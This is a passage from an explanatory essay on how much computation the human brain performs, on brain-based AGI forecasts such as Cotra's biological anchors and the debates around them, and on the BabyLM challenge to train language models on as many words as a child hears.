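Neuroscientists have since found that the retina does much more. It anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Newer estimates come from neural networks that predict the spikes in optic nerve fibres. A network trained on salamander retinas needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre, and one trained on primate retinas needs about 10⁸. For a million fibres, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

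These numbers depend on choices that have little to do with biology. The fibres in the salamander model share most of the computation, so the computation per fibre falls as the model covers more fibres. With about ten fibres, as in a typical experiment, the model would need 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per fibre. Carlsmith got 10⁷ by assuming that 2,500 fibres share one model, and he says he has no clear way to pick the right number of fibres.

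Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the scaling factor depends on what is measured. The brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina but has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Across all the measures Carlsmith considered, the factor ranges from 10³ to 10⁶. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and scaling up the figures from neural networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate is too low.

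He also tried the method on the visual cortex, using a network that labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test. It takes 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. In his middle case, he assumed that a network as robust as human vision would take 100 times as much, and that labelling images occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity:

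10¹⁰ × 100 / (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Carlsmith admits that he made up these percentages, and he compares estimating them to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The visual cortex also responds to an animal's own movements and fills in parts of a scene that the eye never received, so it has no separate section that only labels images.

### A limit from physics

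The limit method uses a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without regard to what it held. Two possible states of the cell have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat for one erased bit is

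k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is body temperature in kelvins. This minimum is the Landauer limit. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

In 2016, Anders Sandberg published a bound about twice as high, because he used less than half the correct value for the heat per bit at body temperature.

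An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits. Today's multiplying circuits erase many more bits per operation, which would lower the figure to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

This doesn't strictly limit how many FLOP/s a machine needs to match the brain, because some hard computations in principle erase no information. The product of two prime numbers determines which two they were, so factoring it loses no information. Yet factoring one such 240-digit number took computers the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. A brain that computed without erasing bits could, in theory, do work that would take an ordinary computer far more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

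Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought this very unlikely, and expected the FLOP/s required to be orders of magnitude below the number of bits the brain erases each second. One reason is that the brain's cells seem to use far more energy per bit erased than the Landauer limit. Michael Frank, who studies computers that avoid erasing bits, thought some of the brain's processes might come close to avoiding it too. Carlsmith agreed with the majority but noted that their best arguments have little to do with Landauer's principle.

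If the majority is right, very detailed simulations of the brain do more computation than a machine would need to match the brain. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation, for example, would need 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, nearly 60 times the number of bits a 20-watt brain could erase per second.

### Signal traffic

Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and doesn't check its results. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared how fast computers move information with how fast they calculate. In a small sample of computers, each trillion FLOP/s came with about 1.7 billion "traversed edges" (steps along the links of a network) per second. The group estimated that signals in the brain cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. If the same ratio held for the brain, it would match a computer with between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

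That balance is a doubtful assumption, because Levy and Calvert estimate that little of the cortex's energy goes to computation. If the brain does less computing for each signal it sends than those machines do, the method's figure is too high.

### Why the experts disagreed

Other published estimates vary even more. Most of those that count synapses fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second. They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assume, so an error in their shared approach would affect them all, and their rough agreement is weak evidence. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

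The experts Carlsmith spoke to disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Anthony Zador thought that very simple models of neurons, or something like them, capture what neurons contribute to the brain's information processing. On that view, anyone who wants a more complicated model has to show that the extra detail matters. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, preferred to plan for the most demanding case until someone shows that a simplification works. Eric Jonas thought that dendrites could conceivably raise the computing power required by one to five orders of magnitude. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity. Several experts said that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend partly on gut feeling or training.

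Carlsmith warns that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower figures. He found the reasons to go below his range more convincing than those to go above it. For example, thousands of neighbouring neurons may together represent only about ten independent quantities, so a machine might not need to model each cell.

He also applied his own mechanistic method to a computer chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually does about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could lead to an overestimate of the brain's computation in the same way. But a method that works at the wrong level of detail can also miss something essential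 and produce an estimate that is too low.

### What the spread means for possibility and for dates

The claim that AGI is possible depends little on whether the right figure is 10¹³ or 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million high-end chips and roughly a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. That would be extremely expensive for the equivalent of one person, but it is physically possible.

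Carlsmith stresses that matching the brain's FLOP/s is only part of the hardware problem, because a machine also has to store information and move it quickly. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses took one byte to store, a machine would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory. At 200 gigabytes per chip, that would require 500 to 5,000 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are far more sensitive to the estimate. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI when a certain sum of money buys as much computing power as the brain has, and assumes that the computing power this sum buys doubles every two years. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s then delays the forecast date by about 20 doublings, or 40 years. Even Carlsmith's narrower range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, covers about 27 years. The same uncertainty affects any forecast that estimates the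 computation needed to train an AGI by multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a childhood.

It also affects estimates of how many artificial minds the world's computers could support. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) cites Carlsmith and Bostrom as having approached that question by counting basic operations. The paper covers AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence. One of its two approaches projects how much computing power AI chips will provide and divides a share of it by the amount each mind is assumed to need. Ten million high-end chips, for instance, could do the arithmetic for a billion minds at 10¹³ FLOP/s each, ten million at 10¹⁵, or only ten at 10²¹.

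Shiller's other approach is to estimate how many such systems people will want, for example as virtual friends or office workers. He expects demand to limit their number more than computing power will, and thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. The digital minds he considers don't have to match a human brain, so they may need much less computation than Carlsmith estimated for the brain.

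## Forecasts that set the brain's computation as the threshold for AGI

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to predict how fast computers will improve. Hans Moravec did both in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain was 10,000 times as powerful as the retina and so performed 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. From the trend in computer speeds, he projected that the best supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI at around the same time.

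Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, earlier than forecast, but human-level AI didn't follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) and says computers reached that speed in 2008, but by then the fastest machine was a hundred times faster than the forecast required.

In a 1998 paper, Moravec raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ and switched to forecasting when cheap computers would match the brain, because he thought AI improves as researchers get access to faster machines. He arrived at the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a similar method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in about 2020. He allowed several more years for the software, which he hoped to get partly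 by studying the brain, and predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. His hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 2025, a $2,000 graphics card could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at standard precision, a hundredth of what he had expected from a $1,000 computer in 2020.

These forecasts compared the brain with the computer that would run an AI, and left out the computation needed to train the AI. Yudkowsky explains that this omission was natural in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program and then simply ran it. Once developers were using far more computation to train a model than to run it once, a forecaster who wanted a biological comparison had to ask how much computation a brain does while it learns.

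### A lifetime of computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computing power to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", by which she meant AI that would raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Transformative AI is not the same as AGI, since a machine could match a person at every mental task and still take a long time to change the economy that much. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's estimate.

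One of her reference points, or anchors, was the computation a brain performs between infancy and a person's most productive years. She took this to last about a billion seconds, or 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The number of years counted hardly affects the result. Counting only the first 18 lowers the total to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The brain's speed matters much more, because Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a lifetime total from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

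Cotra guessed that even if a human lifetime was the right comparison, developers would need about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the lifetime figure of 10²⁴, with a very wide margin of error. Her main reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

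She also suspected that babies start with useful priors, such as expectations about faces and how objects move, and that developers would have to use extra computation to give a machine the same start. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra saw training as a kind of manufacturing. She called her choice of a factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

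### Why the lifetime got only 5%

Cotra's forecast combined six anchors, weighted by how likely she thought each was to be right.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to about age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the brain's scale that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
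| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' brains since the first neurons | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, was too low.

The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. They use the brain to estimate the size of the AI, and experience with artificial networks to estimate how much training an AI of that size needs. Cotra assumed a network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's figure, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Larger networks need more examples. The horizon is the amount of experience the network must go through before it can tell how well it did. In simplified form:

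training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

If the network needs 20 trillion examples of 30 seconds each, training it takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six million times the lifetime anchor. With eight-hour examples, the total is about a thousand times higher. Cotra's middle estimates for the three horizons ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

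She gave the lifetime anchor so little weight mainly because these figures are so far from 10²⁴. For that anchor to be right, developers would need either a network much smaller than the brain or one that learned about as efficiently as a child, and she saw no quick way to get either.

She also argued that if a few orders of magnitude more computation than AlphaStar's training would produce an AI that transformed the economy, some rich company would already have done it. AlphaStar's training had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She therefore ruled out training requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. The absence of such an AI was weaker evidence than it looked, because companies hadn't yet tried training runs of that size.

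To get a date, Cotra projected how quickly computing would become cheaper and algorithms would improve, and how much companies would be willing to spend. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short examples would be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected.

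### Training runs pass the anchor

Developers soon trained models with more computation than the lifetime anchor. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 in the next table are Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for PaLM, a language model from Google, follows from its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens.

| System | Training FLOP | Compared with a lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Compared with a lifetime at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
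|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 times | 0.003 times |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times | 0.025 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | 0.2 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 5 times |

None of these systems made the world economy grow by 30% a year. GPT-4 could write essays and working programs, but it couldn't do the full range of mental work that a person can.

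Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is a fairer test, since she never expected 10²⁴ to be enough. It applied to the methods of 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. Over five years that is a factor of about 240, so training Grok 4 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is a hundred times her adjusted lifetime figure, but about a hundredth of her middle estimate for the lowest of the three neural network anchors. Grok 4 is therefore only weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, because Cotra's distribution for that anchor had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

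### Explaining the miss

One explanation is that matching the brain's lifetime computation is not enough without the brain's way of learning. Carlsmith's estimate also assumed that the machine has the right software. Some researchers expect AGI to need very little computation once the missing algorithm is found. Steven Byrnes, for example, thinks a single graphics chip might be enough to run an AGI. This explanation fits the evidence, but it would fit almost any evidence, because however much computation developers use without reaching AGI, someone can say that the algorithm was wrong. It becomes testable only when a researcher proposes a particular algorithm and shows that it learns more from the same computation.

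Another explanation is that GPT-4's training was less efficient than a brain's learning. If GPT-4 used 20 times a lifetime's computation and still fell short of a person, its training was more than 20 times less efficient. This estimate assumes that they learned the same things, but GPT-4 had covered far more subjects than any person and still made mistakes that few adults would make. The factor could be 2, 20 or 2,000, depending on which abilities we compare.

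Comparing AI systems with each other is easier, because researchers can measure how much training each needs to reach the same level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. If the whole problem were inefficiency by Cotra's factor of a thousand, algorithms that tripled in efficiency every year would close the gap in a little over six years.

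Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation because he thinks some advances can't be expressed as a multiple of computation. He says that if the computation needed halves every two to three years, as Cotra assumes, people should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He doesn't believe they could have. In 2006, researchers couldn't train very deep networks well, however much computing power they had.

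The brain estimate may also be too low. At the top of Carlsmith's range, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation, as the table shows. The artificial neuron that Spieler and colleagues built to imitate a single cell implies about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A lifetime would then take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times what Grok 4 used, and developers wouldn't have passed the anchor. Others think the estimate is too high. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which means even GPT-3 used three times the computation a brain does in 30 years. He judged that GPT-3 matched at most a tenth of the brain, mainly the parts that handle language, and concluded that the brain uses computation at least ten times more efficiently. We can't tell from the training runs which estimate is right, because nobody knows how much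 computation a perfectly efficient learner would need.

The strongest case for the anchor is that AI gained important abilities near 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM and GPT-4, whose training computation was within a factor of 20 of the threshold, were among the first systems that could explain a joke, pass university exams and write useful code on request. On this view, a brain's worth of learning produces roughly a brain's worth of ability, but a machine trained on text acquires different abilities from a child. The timing is suggestive, but AI improved a great deal throughout the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, as training computation rose more than a thousandfold. Any threshold between about 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have been crossed in that period. Counting the anchor as a success also requires accepting a looser standard than AGI or transformative AI after seeing the results.

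These explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right. But the training runs do rule out the simple idea that using as many FLOP as a brain does in its first 32 years, by any method, will produce a general intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should have expected such a rule to hold. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. He therefore thinks an argument from the amount of computation should be no better than the argument from watts, and that it seems more persuasive only because we know less about how brains compute.

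He adds that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the available computing power. Yudkowsky is still confident that engineers could eventually build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another each second. The brain's computation is therefore a poor guide to what AGI needs, and is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

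The comparison with watts goes too far in one respect. By 2020, researchers had good evidence that neural networks improve in a regular way when developers use more computation to train them, but no comparable evidence about supplying the right number of watts. The evidence about computation still supports Yudkowsky's main point about the lifetime anchor, because it comes from artificial networks and gives no reason to think that 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that comes from the brain, is a special amount of training computation.

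Cotra herself gave little weight to the lifetime anchor, so criticism of it alone would hardly change her predicted date. Yudkowsky's objection matters more to her forecast because the neural network and genome anchors, which together have 75% of the weight, also start from the brain's FLOP/s.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, defended the method in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He quotes Cotra's argument that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody may well succeed by that route or a cheaper one. On this view, the calculation gives a rough latest date, which he calls a soft upper bound, even if AI doesn't resemble the brain or come from today's methods. He also thinks Moravec deserves more credit. Most people in 1988 would have dismissed human-level AI entirely, and if it arrives in the next few decades,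 Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been much closer than that dismissal.

Yudkowsky replies that an upper bound requires a method that works. He suspected that GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3 as developers scaled it up. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further ideas. Models have since improved far more than Yudkowsky's guess suggests, which favours Karnofsky. It isn't a clean test, though, because developers have added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning as well as scaling up the design.

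Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't both deny that the calculation gives a latest date and claim that its date is predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection is partly fair, and revises his position to say that we can learn very little from the calculation and that he has separate reasons to expect AI sooner.

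### Where the date went wrong

By 2026, a date in the 2050s seemed too late to many forecasters, but the error came mainly from an assumption about algorithms, not from the comparison with the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later version of her model with what happened. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. She had warned that she had researched this part of the model least.

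The forecast assumed that, overall, the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Actual growth was 10.7-fold a year. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Crox put the new rates into the later model and got a date of 2030.

The choice of anchor made much less difference. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This could mean Cotra's weights were sensible or she was lucky. It doesn't confirm her estimate of the brain's computation, since 2030 is itself a forecast.

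### Forecasting from AI's own record

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular AI forecasts, now bases its forecasts on what AI systems can do. Its main milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is much narrower than AGI, and forecasting it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation.

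The group's original model used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the trend in these horizons sets how much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. Like Cotra's method, this one has a threshold measured in computation, but the threshold is based on the performance of earlier AI systems.

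The 2026 update also uses two other measures as evidence: uplift, or how much AI speeds up its users' work, and the revenue of AI companies, which gives some idea of how much useful work customers think they are getting. Because of this evidence, the group moved its forecast slightly earlier and became somewhat more confident in it.

Forecasters can check these measures every few months, while the brain's FLOP/s may stay uncertain for decades. But they still have to decide how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace a programmer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it seriously sped up its own development, and the corresponding figure on METR's scale could be quite different. Cotra made a similar judgement when she chose between examples that last seconds and examples that last years.

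## Training language models on as many words as a child hears

Developers have passed the brain's lifetime total of computation, but their models still need far more text than a person does. Suppose someone hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, as Dwarkesh assumes, for 16 hours a day until the age of 18:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Thirty trillion tokens, an amount within the range for frontier models, come to about 23 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many.

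### Counting what children hear

Recordings suggest that 2,000 words an hour is too high for young children. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) gave wearable recorders to 329 American families with children aged two months to four years, and used software to count the words adults spoke near the child. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites that study for an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, while 2,000 an hour would give nearly 12 million. Older children can make up much of the difference by reading, since an hour a day at 200 words a minute adds 4.4 million words a year.

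These counts include speech that the child overhears. Tsimane children in lowland Bolivia learn to talk, although Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) observed that people spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking directly to children under four.

In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models receive four to five orders of magnitude more language than children do. The gap has grown since then because developers train on more text. At Gilkerson's rates, a child hears 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve, so a corpus of 30 trillion tokens is about 270,000 to 960,000 times as large.

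However, these ratios compare how many words children and models receive, and a developer with trillions of words available has little reason to use fewer. To find out how much a model can learn from as many words as a child hears, someone has to train one on that many.

### A competition with a word limit

The BabyLM Challenge has asked research teams every year since 2023 to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its main tracks limit the training text to 100 million words, which is the number a child hears by age twelve, rounded up, or to 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

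The organisers supply a collection of text, though teams could use their own in later rounds. Warstadt and colleagues report that about 56% of the 2023 collection was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up 31% of the text and speech addressed to children only 5%, because fewer than 10 million words of speech to children have been transcribed.

Half of each entry's overall score in 2023 came from a grammar test called BLiMP and a supplement to it. BLiMP consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys to the house are lost" and "the keys to the house is lost". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The supplement applied the same method to dialogue and questions.

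GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The small models scored no better than chance on GLUE without further training, so the organisers let teams fine-tune them on labelled examples of each task.

Another test, MSGS, measures whether a model tends to follow grammatical rules or superficial ones. The model first learns from sentences that fit one rule of each kind equally well, for example "the sentence contains an adjective" (grammatical) and "the sentence contains the word *the*" (superficial). Researchers then show it sentences that fit only one of the rules. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

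### What the 2023 winner beat

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both main tracks with a model called ELC-BERT. The organisers compared the entries with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
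| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

ELC-BERT's overall score was 0.74, against 0.71 for Llama 2. Without MSGS, which counted for 20% of the total, Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead. The comparison on GLUE also favoured the small models, because their makers could fine-tune them, while Llama 2 was given only a few examples in its input.

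The grammar result is more impressive. A model trained on about one fifteen-thousandth as much text as Llama 2 matched it on BLiMP and came within a few points of the human score. So a large model doesn't need most of its trillions of words of training text to learn the kind of grammar BLiMP covers. This doesn't apply to the other things it learns from that text, such as chemistry, law or programming.

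Changes to the network's design and to the task it trains on helped most. ELC-BERT builds on an earlier network that combined several known improvements, and each layer of ELC-BERT can use the outputs of all earlier layers. It also learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides, while most chatbots learn by predicting the next word. Other teams improved their models by training on shorter passages or by having one small model learn from another.

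The most popular idea was curriculum learning, in which the model learns from easy material first, as children are often thought to do. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it, sorting text by sentence length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and most found no consistent improvement. One team systematically compared many such schemes and found few gains.

### Reading the same text two thousand times

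Charpentier and Samuel trained ELC-BERT on 100 million words of text, but they repeated the text more than 450 times. The model therefore processed about 45 billion words, roughly 450 times as many as a child hears growing up. In the smaller track, they made more than 2,000 passes through the data.

This approach did well again in the 2024 round, since entries that used more computation tended to score higher, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Charpentier and Samuel won with GPT-BERT, which learns both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next one. Since 2025 the rules have limited training to about ten passes through the data, partly because children don't hear everything hundreds of times and partly to help teams with fewer computers.

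Under that limit, extra computation no longer predicted success in the two main tracks, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the organisers' retrained GPT-BERT models. The best of these averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the winning entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and the best baseline 57.3. Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser built that winner, concentrating its training on the hidden words it predicted least accurately. Curriculum learning was again the most common approach, but the best results again came from new designs and training tasks.

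Despite the 2025 result, more computation can still help when text is scarce, depending on how researchers use it. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained ordinary networks of many sizes on a fixed amount of text. Beyond a certain size, larger networks fitted the training text more closely but did worse on some tests, especially with little text. The researchers also tried passing each word through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding many parameters. With 10 million words of training text, this raised the average score to 46.2, from 45.1 for the best ordinary network. More than 16 repetitions lowered the score slightly.

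All these models use far less computation than a child's brain. One of the organisers' 2025 baselines has about 120 million parameters and was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of twelve, over 300,000 times as much. BabyLM therefore matches models to children on words but not on computation, and nobody knows what a model could learn from 100 million words if it used as much computation as a child's brain and used it well.

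### The 2026 round

The 2026 workshop will take place in Budapest in late October, so the standings entrants have reported are provisional. The tracks for 10 and 100 million words of English return, along with a new one that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese.

Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their model ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from having a large language model summarise the English text and translate it into the other two languages. The rules allow this, but it complicates the comparison with a child, because the large model learned these skills from far more than 100 million words. Parents also simplify what they say to children, but they learn to do so from far fewer words than the trillions used to train a large model.

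In the 100-million-word track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports two entries, which placed sixth and seventh out of 55. One of them had the track's best score at the time on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about objects, space and people. That score was 59.5%, where guessing gets 50%.

### What the small models cannot do

These models learn much of English grammar from 100 million words but, as the EWoK result shows, very little about the world the words describe. A twelve-year-old would find most EWoK questions easy.

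The small models also lack robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from material in the input. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the 2025 entries with instructions and examples, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't use them reliably. They cite Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the internal mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The limit may come from present methods rather than from the small amount of data, since a child can learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation.

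Models trained on 100 million words are also weak at conversation. Raha Askari and colleagues (2025) found that they did much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the ordinary conventions of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

Even in grammar, the high scores depend on which constructions the test covers. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might move the first one instead and ask, "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) had 30 children aged three to five ask questions like this. None of them made that mistake, though they made others.

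Language models trained on as many words as a child hears barely beat chance on question formation, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The models were trained on up to 50 million words, and more text within that range didn't help. On a wider set of constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

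### What they show about children

Linguists are interested in these results because Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with knowledge specific to language. Some researchers now say language models refute him, since the networks have no such knowledge built in. Bazin and colleagues answer that the BabyLM results don't support this. The best model they reviewed scored 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while individual people scored about 89% and a majority vote of people scored 96%. They also say the models' failures don't prove Chomsky right, because a different network without built-in grammar might succeed.

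They add that children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing about 50 million words. At Gilkerson's rates, a child would hear only 10 to 35 million by then, so children may learn grammar from even fewer words than that estimate suggests.

Much of the retrospective is about how different the training is from childhood. Even ten passes through the text give a model an advantage over a child who hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think this assumes too much about how children learn grammar. There is also no agreement on what a realistic collection of text contains. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no speech addressed to children. Many of the best models work by filling in blanks, so they can't easily produce sentences in order, as a speaker must.

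Bazin and colleagues also found that training a model on conversations with children rather than on Wikipedia made little consistent difference. They conclude that children and language models learn by different computations, reasoning that a good model of a child should respond to the kind of language a child hears. This argument is weaker than their others. As they acknowledge, researchers disagree about how important child-directed speech is even for children, and a test using sentence pairs may miss what such speech teaches.

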